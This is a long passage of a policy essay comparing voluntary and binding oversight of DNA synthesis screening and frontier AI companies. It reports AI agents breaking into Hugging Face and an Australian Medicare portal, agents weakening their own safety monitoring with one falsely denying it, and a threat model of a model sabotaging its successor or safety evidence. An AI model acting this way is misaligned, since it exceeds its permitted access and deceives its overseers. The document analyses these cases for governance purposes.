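A few companies were screening orders by the early 2000s, although no law required it. In June 2006 a reporter for The Guardian had a short fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) says suppliers probably took the story as a warning that misuse of one company's DNA would damage the whole industry. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations out of a similar fear. In the summer of 2006 seven suppliers formed a consortium, partly to prevent misuse and partly to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong.

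In 2009 suppliers fought what the journal Nature called a "standards war". A group founded by German firms was finishing a code under which human experts would examine suspicious matches. Two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper automatic check against a prepared list. Critics said many firms already screened orders better than this, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within about two months. In November they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required expert review. Members also had to check customers and keep records for eight years.

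This episode supports the argument that soft law allows useful experimentation, because the stronger of two competing rules won out before any legislature could have held a hearing.

### From guidance to a funding condition

A US government working group that first met in 2007 also preferred voluntary guidelines, because they would be easier to update than legislation and would not require a new regulator. The health department's 2010 guidance asked suppliers to check orders for double-stranded DNA against the pathogens and toxins that American law already controlled. By 2015 most suppliers were complying, according to a J. Craig Venter Institute report that Epstein and colleagues cite.

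Updating the guidance was harder. The department had promised regular reviews, but its first attempt, in 2018, produced no update, and it did not issue new guidance until October 2023. The industry consortium revised its own protocol twice in the same period. The 2023 guidance added RNA and dangerous sequences from organisms not on the control lists. It also covered makers of benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

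In April 2024 the White House went further with OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). From April 2025, federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. This gave suppliers a strong commercial reason to comply, since federally funded bodies make up roughly three-quarters of American customers, according to an estimate in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. But suppliers only had to declare that they met the standard. Two agencies were supposed to develop technical specifications and tests, and neither had done so when President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. The campaign group ARI complained in its *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that relying on suppliers' own word had "permitted dangerous gaps".

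Trump's May 2025 order, which also suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) told the White House in a letter that it was still unclear whether a new version existed. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027.

The new policy is much stricter than the old one. According to NTI, federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test the suppliers. A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution.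 In Wang's (2026) Chinese-language report for China Science Daily, Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford University, calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

The policy still covers only customers with federal funding. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that serves only private customers can legally ignore the policy.

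### Why 90 percent coverage is not 90 percent protection

Voluntary screening of synthetic DNA orders can fail even if most suppliers take part, because a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Many other voluntary rules bring most of their benefit with partial compliance. For example, if nine of ten similar factories halve their pollution, total pollution falls by 45 percent.

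If nine of ten suppliers screen perfectly, the protection depends on what the buyer knows and on what happens after a supplier refuses an order.

| Situation | Chance that the buyer gets the DNA |
|---|---|
| The buyer chooses one supplier at random and gives up if refused | 10 percent |
| The buyer keeps trying, and each refusal has a 50 percent chance of leading to arrest first | 20 percent |
| The buyer keeps trying, and refusals have no consequences | 100 percent |
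| The buyer knows which supplier does not screen | 100 percent |

Raising coverage to 99 suppliers out of 100 would reduce the first two figures to 1 and 2 percent but leave the others at 100. Reporting suspicious orders therefore matters as much as refusing them, and so does uncertainty about which suppliers screen. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen by 2030, with enough secrecy that a bad actor cannot easily identify the rest (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

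That secrecy is hard to combine with a funding condition, because honest researchers need to know which suppliers qualify. A law covering every supplier avoids this conflict, at least among companies that obey it.

Market share can also give a false impression of safety. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Even if the firms that screen fill 95 percent of orders, a malicious buyer can still go to one that doesn't.

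Screening also puts firms at a cost disadvantage. The price of synthetic DNA has dropped steadily, while the experts who investigate matches remain expensive. A $5 check would be 5 percent of the price of a $100 order but 20 percent of a $25 order. A rival that skips the check can charge less. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* warns that this can discourage even firms that see the value of screening, since they bear the costs while society gets the benefit. The threat of a lawsuit does little to correct this, because no DNA supplier could pay for the damage a pandemic causes.

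A reactor operator that left INPO would risk losing its insurance, but a DNA supplier outside the consortium faces no comparable loss unless it wants to sell to customers with federal grants.

### Moves towards a legal duty

Several governments are now considering a duty to screen synthetic DNA orders regardless of who pays for them. The table also includes the new American funding policy for comparison.

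| Measure | Who would have to screen | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Use verified software, check customers, report suspicious orders | Issued, with full effect in October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | All gene synthesis providers | Screen orders and customers under Commerce Department rules | Introduced in January 2026, not passed |
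| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Screen orders, check customers, report suspicions | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK guidance of October 2024 | Suppliers operating in the UK, voluntarily | Screen orders, check customers, keep records | Government deciding whether to make it binding |

The European proposal has the clearest penalties. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and a company that broke the rules could be fined up to 5 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, according to Mehta and Hopkins. The proposal also covers benchtop machines, and White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes an advisory group that would monitor new risks.

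Britain has moved more slowly. The UK government's report *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) said in July that ministers would decide within 12 months whether to put the screening guidance into law. The prime minister has since changed, but The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering amending existing laws.

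In the United States, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the first bipartisan bill to require screening across the private sector. The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the combined bill early in its next term. Legislators in California and New York have also introduced bills.

A screening duty can be delayed for reasons unrelated to screening. New Zealand's government included one in a wider bill on gene technology, which has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

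### Why the industry supports a mandate

In June 2026 the heads of several American DNA suppliers signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. AI could make it easier to design dangerous sequences, so AI companies have a reason to want orders screened before the DNA is made. They would also bear little of the burden, because the duty would fall on the suppliers.

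The suppliers' support for a mandate is more telling, and they have several reasons for it. Many of the largest already screen, so a mandate would mainly raise the costs of competitors that don't. The European Commission likewise argues that missing or inconsistent national rules "fail to offer a level playing field to competitors". Suppliers also want to keep the public's trust, and would rather follow one national law than many state ones. The letter's signatories ask for "a consistent national standard rather than a patchwork of conflicting laws". A Maryland trade association made the same argument against a state bill in 2021, and the sponsors then withdrew it.

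Many DNA suppliers already pay to screen orders, unlike the Japanese utilities that lobbied against compulsory safety measures. Their support for a mandate is good evidence that the industry can afford one, but weaker evidence that it would be strict enough, since firms are likely to favour a standard they already meet. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that large suppliers can absorb the costs of regulation more easily than small ones and could use regulation to entrench themselves.

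### What a mandate could miss

Scientists keep learning which sequences are dangerous, so any list of them needs frequent updates. In 2010 a National Academies study found that nobody could yet reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University welcomed the voluntary guidance that year and argued against stricter oversight, partly because she thought an official database would probably be too slow to keep up with biology. By 2021 she was testifying in favour of Maryland's binding bill. Mehta and Hopkins also support a mandate, but they expect AI tools for designing new sequences to quickly make rules based on fixed lists obsolete.

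In 2004 Congress made the unauthorised synthesis of smallpox virus a crime, but it defined the virus badly, to include anything with at least 85 percent of its gene sequence. This arguably covered the harmless relative that doctors use as a smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that an innocent order could involve them in a serious felony, and in 2006 a federal advisory board recommended repeal. A screening statute that specified lists and software could cause similar problems. If a legislature had required the cheap automatic check in the summer of 2009, suppliers might have had to keep using it after their own industry rejected it.

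Benchtop machines are a second gap. Gronvall points out in Wang's report that the November policy covers new machines but not the many already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but doesn't require them to. The gap should shrink as laboratories replace their equipment, but a mandate that applied only to DNA suppliers would not close it.

Foreign suppliers are harder for American law to reach, but Mehta and Hopkins think it could influence many of them, because the United States buys 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA and they want access to that market. Large Chinese companies such as BGI already belong to the industry consortium, although China has no national screening policy. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that an American mandate could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders.

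The weakest-link problem also applies here. A supplier with no American customers can ignore American law without losing business, and half of all orders could still go to companies the mandate does not cover. Adding the European Union would help, since a company would then have to give up two large markets to avoid screening. Even so, a national mandate would work best against buyers who cannot easily import DNA or who would attract attention by trying.

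### A fixed duty with adjustable standards

Lawmakers could address outdated lists by splitting the rules between a statute and an agency. The statute would contain the duties that seldom need to change, such as screening every order, verifying customers, reporting suspicions and submitting to tests. The agency would set the technical standards and revise them as biology advances. NTI proposes that the Commerce Department issue binding rules within a year of a new law and review them every two years, while NIST tests the screening software.

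This combination suits DNA screening well. Soft law produced workable methods, but suppliers that refuse to use them have no legal reason to change. The voluntary guidance of 2010 went 13 years without a revision, which weakens the usual objection that hard law is slow to change. A statute could at least give a named agency the duty and the money to keep the standards current. The 15-month delay to the November policy shows that a deadline alone would not be enough. That policy makes NIST's work depend on available funding, and Endy is not sure the money will arrive.

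The standards should also specify what a screening system must detect, rather than which method it must use. NIST could then send suppliers realistic test orders and certify the suppliers that recognised the dangerous ones. It would not depend on data that companies chose to show it, as the regulator at Hamaoka did. Companies could also adopt better software without waiting for a new rule. But Mehta and Hopkins warn that a mandate becomes a formality without reliable ways to measure how well screening works, and these are only now emerging.

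Adjustable standards can be weakened. Officials narrowed the 2024 framework's list of sequences between April and September of that year, after stakeholders commented on it. The change may have been sensible, since a list that is too broad wastes experts' time on harmless orders. But an industry can also have too much say over its own standards, as happened with Japan's tsunami estimates. NIST will need advice from DNA suppliers because they know the most about screening. To keep suppliers from setting their own standards, Congress could require NIST to publish its reasons, though not the sensitive details, whenever it relaxes one.

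## Safety promises by frontier AI companies

The AI executives who asked Congress to make DNA screening compulsory govern their own models mostly through voluntary promises. Only a few companies build frontier AI, so even one company's promise could matter a great deal. But a company that keeps its promise may have to hold back a product while its rivals sell theirs.

### The first promises, in 2023 and 2024

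In 2023 President Joe Biden's administration obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and bring in outside experts for some of the testing. They would also protect unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. The companies intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". More than three years later Congress has passed no such law, though a few states have legislated on parts of the subject.

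These commitments were easy to keep. They covered only models more powerful than the best one a company already had, and the duty to test applied only to major public releases. A company could therefore use a new model internally for months without testing it and still honor the commitments. None of the eight commitments required a company to stop, whatever its tests found.

Sixteen organisations went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists most of the large American developers among the signers, along with Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. Each agreed to decide what level of risk it considered intolerable and to publish a framework for staying below it. The companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below that level, according to Infosecurity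 Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, particularly welcomed the promise to halt.

The signers, eventually 20 in all, were supposed to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Many did, and Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others. But writing a framework costs a company far less than abandoning a model.

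People disagreed early on about how much the Seoul promises were worth. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued in 2024 that companies could break them without serious consequences, and called for binding law. A reader who had studied voluntary commitments in other industries replied that breaking one hurts a company more than it seems to, because the company appears untrustworthy to its own staff and to regulators. It may also face claims that it misled customers or investors if it used the promise to sell a product or shares.

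Google's experience supports the sceptics. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, the company said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew that promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation. Wildeford accepts that the change may have been right on its merits, but is concerned that companies tend to make bold promises when the public is worried and drop them quietly when the market changes.

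### How Anthropic's thresholds worked

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted mainly of if-then rules. If a model became capable enough, for instance at helping people make biological weapons, the company would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because nobody yet knew what such models would be like.

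The original policy also covered what would happen if the safeguards were not ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a sentence saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing both development and deployment in that case. It had promised to act before any harm occurred, and it could test for the trigger in its own laboratory.

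The thresholds had a practical effect in May 2025, when Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. The main safeguard was a set of filters that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed its staff to develop these filters, at a reasonable cost to the company. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its own. Nobody can check how much of this would have happened anyway, but the filters are better evidence of a practical effect than a published framework is, because Anthropic changed a product it was selling.

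Determining whether a model had reached a threshold was difficult. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

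Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. This is sensible when the safeguards impose little burden. Stopping for a year on the same evidence is much harder to justify, and a short pause would bring little information if the relevant study takes longer to finish. In the worked example earlier, waiting was worthwhile only because the test revealed the danger.

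### What the 2026 revision dropped

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ greatly. If a model could help a well-funded team of experts make weapons much deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic says it would extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that such a team could not misuse or steal the model, which would probably require considerably better security.

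In place of the old commitments, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to have outside experts review the reports in some circumstances. It said its models at the time did not require that review.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. The ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade others that a threshold mattered. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so the regulation Anthropic had hoped for had not come. A single company might also be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place. RAND, for example, had said that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

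Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement to Business Insider in which the company also cited "heightened competition".

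Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise before keeping it required a serious sacrifice. The safeguards it had put in place did not require such a sacrifice, which fits Marchant's observation that companies follow guidelines most readily when doing so suits them.

Competition also makes a large difference in the worked example. There, a firm would test first if skipping the test was sure to bring a loss above 5, such as damage to its reputation. If whoever deploys first takes the whole market and a rival skips the test, the loss has to exceed 14.

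### Whether a lone pause helps

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, since Anthropic had seemed the most likely to keep them.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum giving the personal views of someone at Anthropic, defends the change. It points out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a firmer promise. This fairly answers the charge of bad faith, but it also means the promise was weakest in a race against less careful companies, which is when the public would have relied on it most.

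Critics and defenders also disagree about whether a lone pause would make the world safer. Suppose a careful developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its only rival has a 6 percent chance. If both go ahead, the combined risk is about 8 percent. If the careful developer stops, the risk falls to 6 percent. But if its research and example have been making its rival safer, and the rival's risk would be 9 percent without them, stopping would raise the total risk from about 8 percent to 9 percent.

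With these invented figures, the careful developer should carry on only if its presence lowers the rival's risk by at least about 2 percentage points. Anthropic may have such an effect, since competitors copied its policy and its filters. But no one has measured the effect, and the company has a large financial interest in believing that it is big enough. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals could make the same argument, and several might do so at once.

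In a more promising part of version 3.0, Anthropic says it will follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This condition removes the fear of losing the market to a careless rival. But the promise depends entirely on that confidence, and Anthropic has no right to inspect other companies' laboratories. According to the policy, the recommendations would probably work best if third parties judged the safety arguments of all the main developers.

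Anthropic's reports soon received some outside scrutiny. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up research, provisionally defined as fitting two years of earlier AI progress into one. In November 2026 the company said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said it had understated how much progress was accelerating. Anthropic had given METR internal data for a separate assessment, but it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outside review can evidently correct a company's account, but the public still cannot check much of the evidence.

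At the research threshold, Anthropic plans under Version 3.0 to pursue ambitious security projects, and to keep central records of its AI development and use AI to search them for problems. It also plans to submit its risk reports to at least one independent reviewer, but the plans do not include a pause.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The company leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, which had both signed at Seoul.

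Each company agreed to four steps, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) sets out:

1. Monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
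3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive the reports.

These steps make an important improvement on the 2023 commitments by starting monitoring during training rather than before a public release. Requiring an outside check on the controls is also useful. But as Rugaber and colleagues note, the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. The signers also did not agree on any level of risk at which they would stop.

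| Promise | Who made it | When a company must stop |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Leading AI companies | Never |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic | When safeguards fall behind a model's abilities |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 organisations, later 20 | When safeguards cannot keep risks below set thresholds |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Anthropic | No unconditional duty |
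| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Six companies | Never |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced any means of enforcement. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. This gives evaluators some reason to be lenient, since a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time.

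Under the accord's four steps, each company polices itself with the help of an auditor it has picked. The steps do not provide for companies to police one another, although Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Nuclear operators in INPO, by contrast, send engineers into one another's plants and tell every chief executive the results. If the auditors' reports stay private, an AI developer will learn little about whether its rivals are keeping the agreement.

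In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is more critical. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), he objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

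The companies know the most about their models, so their involvement need not be a fatal flaw. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) had considered a similar offer that July, after AI executives asked the leaders of seven large democracies to share some oversight with them through common standards. It recommended accepting if governments and civil society also helped write the standards and the standards were enforceable. The Joint Commitment could develop in that direction, since its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Zuckerberg described it as a start. But earlier the same day, Trump had promised not to support "guardrails" on AI.

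Wildeford points out that aviation followed a similar path, with airlines adopting safety practices that later became the basis for federal rules. Aviation had decades to do this, and he doubts that AI developers will have as long.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into computer systems. In the best-known incident, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Duball says this breach started the latest push for safety measures. According to a New York Times report he cites, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months earlier, executives had pressed for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks.

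In June another OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month.

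Several responses followed:

- **A lawsuit.** A safety group and a law firm brought a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. They allege that it violated California's law against computer fraud, and that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the model acted autonomously.
- **Subpoenas.** The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).
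- **New pledges.** The Joint Commitment's promise that models will not hack other systems seems to be a direct reply to the breaches.

Thierer expects pressures such as lawsuits and consumer-protection agencies to correct companies whose voluntary measures fail. The subpoenas also support the reader who told the Center for AI Safety that broken promises carry legal risks, because the commission can act against deceptive business practices and was reportedly asking about safeguards. Investors may start to apply pressure too. Duball notes that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing.

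People also learned from the incidents, which did fairly little harm and caused no catastrophe. Gans argued that some dangers appear only in use, and the breaches showed governments that agents could enter systems without permission.

But conditions for correcting the harm afterward were nearly ideal. The known harm was small, and the developer responsible was large, well known and subject to American courts. Yet Australia waited about three months to learn of a breach of its own health data because it depended on OpenAI to report it. Such a delay matters little if the damage has already stopped. If an agent had copied itself to other computers or stolen material that someone could use in a weapon, those three months might have been the only time when anyone could have contained the damage.

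The staff warnings at OpenAI are also discouraging. If the New York Times report is right, people inside the company saw the problem in time to prevent a breach, but the company did not take adequate precautions until outsiders were involved. TEPCO similarly failed to act adequately on its tsunami estimate, with vastly greater consequences.

On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless persistence with a task but had no satisfactory explanation. People can correct a mistake only after they notice it, so a monitoring failure is more worrying than its immediate damage suggests.

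Anthropic's policy has a threshold for systems that could, through sabotage, permanently make a later global catastrophe much more likely. For instance, a model that helps to train its successor might secretly alter it, or tamper with the evidence that staff use to judge its safety. Under the policy, irreversible sabotage generally means sabotage that nobody notices. By the time the harm became visible, the sabotage might be years old and have affected every later model.

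Wildeford makes the same point about scale with the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, which collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. The collapse led the state to pass its first dam safety law. If it had killed everyone on Earth, he writes, nobody would have been left to pass one. The 2026 incidents were similar in scale to the dam collapse, or much milder. They are reasonable evidence that people can learn from small AI failures, but they don't show that a small failure will always come before a catastrophic one.

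### Delays and shared limits

Some companies have held back models. The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", according to Rugaber and colleagues. Holding back a model loses a developer some sales, so it is better evidence of restraint than signing an accord. But the public must rely on the company's own account of why it stopped and what would make it start again.

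On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", arguing that it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and numbered more than 1,000 within a week, according to the Center for AI Safety's count in *AISN #86* (2026).

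Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. The company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on AI capabilities. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay.

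The decision does not fit what either side had said about the February revision. Anthropic chose to pause alone after arguing that lone pauses could be harmful. It also gave up at least six weeks in a very competitive market, although its critics had expected it to do little that would interfere with business. A delay with a likely end date is easier to accept than the open-ended pause in the old policy, much as the biologists of 1974 could accept a halt that they would review in seven months. The delay also depends on the judgment of the current management, which could shorten it at any time without breaking a binding promise.

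In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. The effect may be this small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and other developers have not stopped.

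If the estimate is roughly right, the delay does very little to postpone danger. Its value depends on what Anthropic's staff do with the six weeks. Better security would make the next model harder to steal, and that benefit would last after training resumed.

A joint limit could achieve more than separate delays. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits to what their models can do, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Fauchet (2026) reports in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that Altman quickly endorsed the idea. The proposal addresses Anthropic's main objection to pausing, because no participant would lose ground to another.

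A shared limit would still need a reliable measure of capability. Anthropic could not tell for certain whether its models had crossed its own biological threshold, even though no rival was trying to persuade it that they had not. A company close to the limit would have a strong commercial reason to prefer whichever test gave the lower score. The developers would therefore have to agree on the tests in advance and let someone else run them.

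Newcomers and foreign laboratories also pose a problem for voluntary limits. Fauchet, an engineering professor at Vanderbilt University, argues that such limits reward whoever ignores them, and that an American agreement would be largely symbolic if China and Europe followed different rules. He wants the leading companies to agree first on limits and ways to verify them, then take the agreement to governments around the world.

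The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is the closest thing so far to an international agreement. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Prompt alerts would at least address what went wrong in the Medicare case.

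The Paris Call contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it. The two governments had agreed to set up their own channel for handling AI incidents during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. Trump said a few days later that he had not wanted to cooperate too closely, "because we're leading".

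## The dispute over binding rules for frontier AI

An AI company can withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Three American states and the European Union have passed binding rules for frontier AI, but these mostly govern what developers disclose and how they manage risk. People still disagree about whether a government should be able to stop a model before anyone uses it. The question became urgent for both sides in June 2026, when the US government forced two models off the market without a law written for that purpose.

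### What binds developers now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It puts similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

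The EU AI Act of 2024 also regulates how companies manage risk. A company whose general-purpose model could cause harm on a very large scale must test the model, protect it from theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice supplies the detail for these binding duties, as Boyle thought the IAEA's safety standards could do for nuclear treaties. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused and must show compliance in some other way.

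| Rule | Main duty | Can an authority stop a release beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and yearly audits | No |
| EU AI Act | Risk management | Companies need no prior approval, but the European Commission can require them to restrict or withdraw a model |

The bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but the governor's amendments removed that ban. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks instead.

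A duty to publish a framework makes a company's promises easier to enforce, but only while they remain in the framework. Under SB 53, a developer can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its commitment to pause and still complied with the law.

The duty to report incidents also has a gap. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident with those in a federal draft. The state laws cover cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but otherwise they generally require harm, such as a death or injury. A company therefore might not have to report a model that escaped its controls but hurt nobody. Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on near misses because they reveal weaknesses while they are still easy to fix.

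### The voluntary review and the export controls

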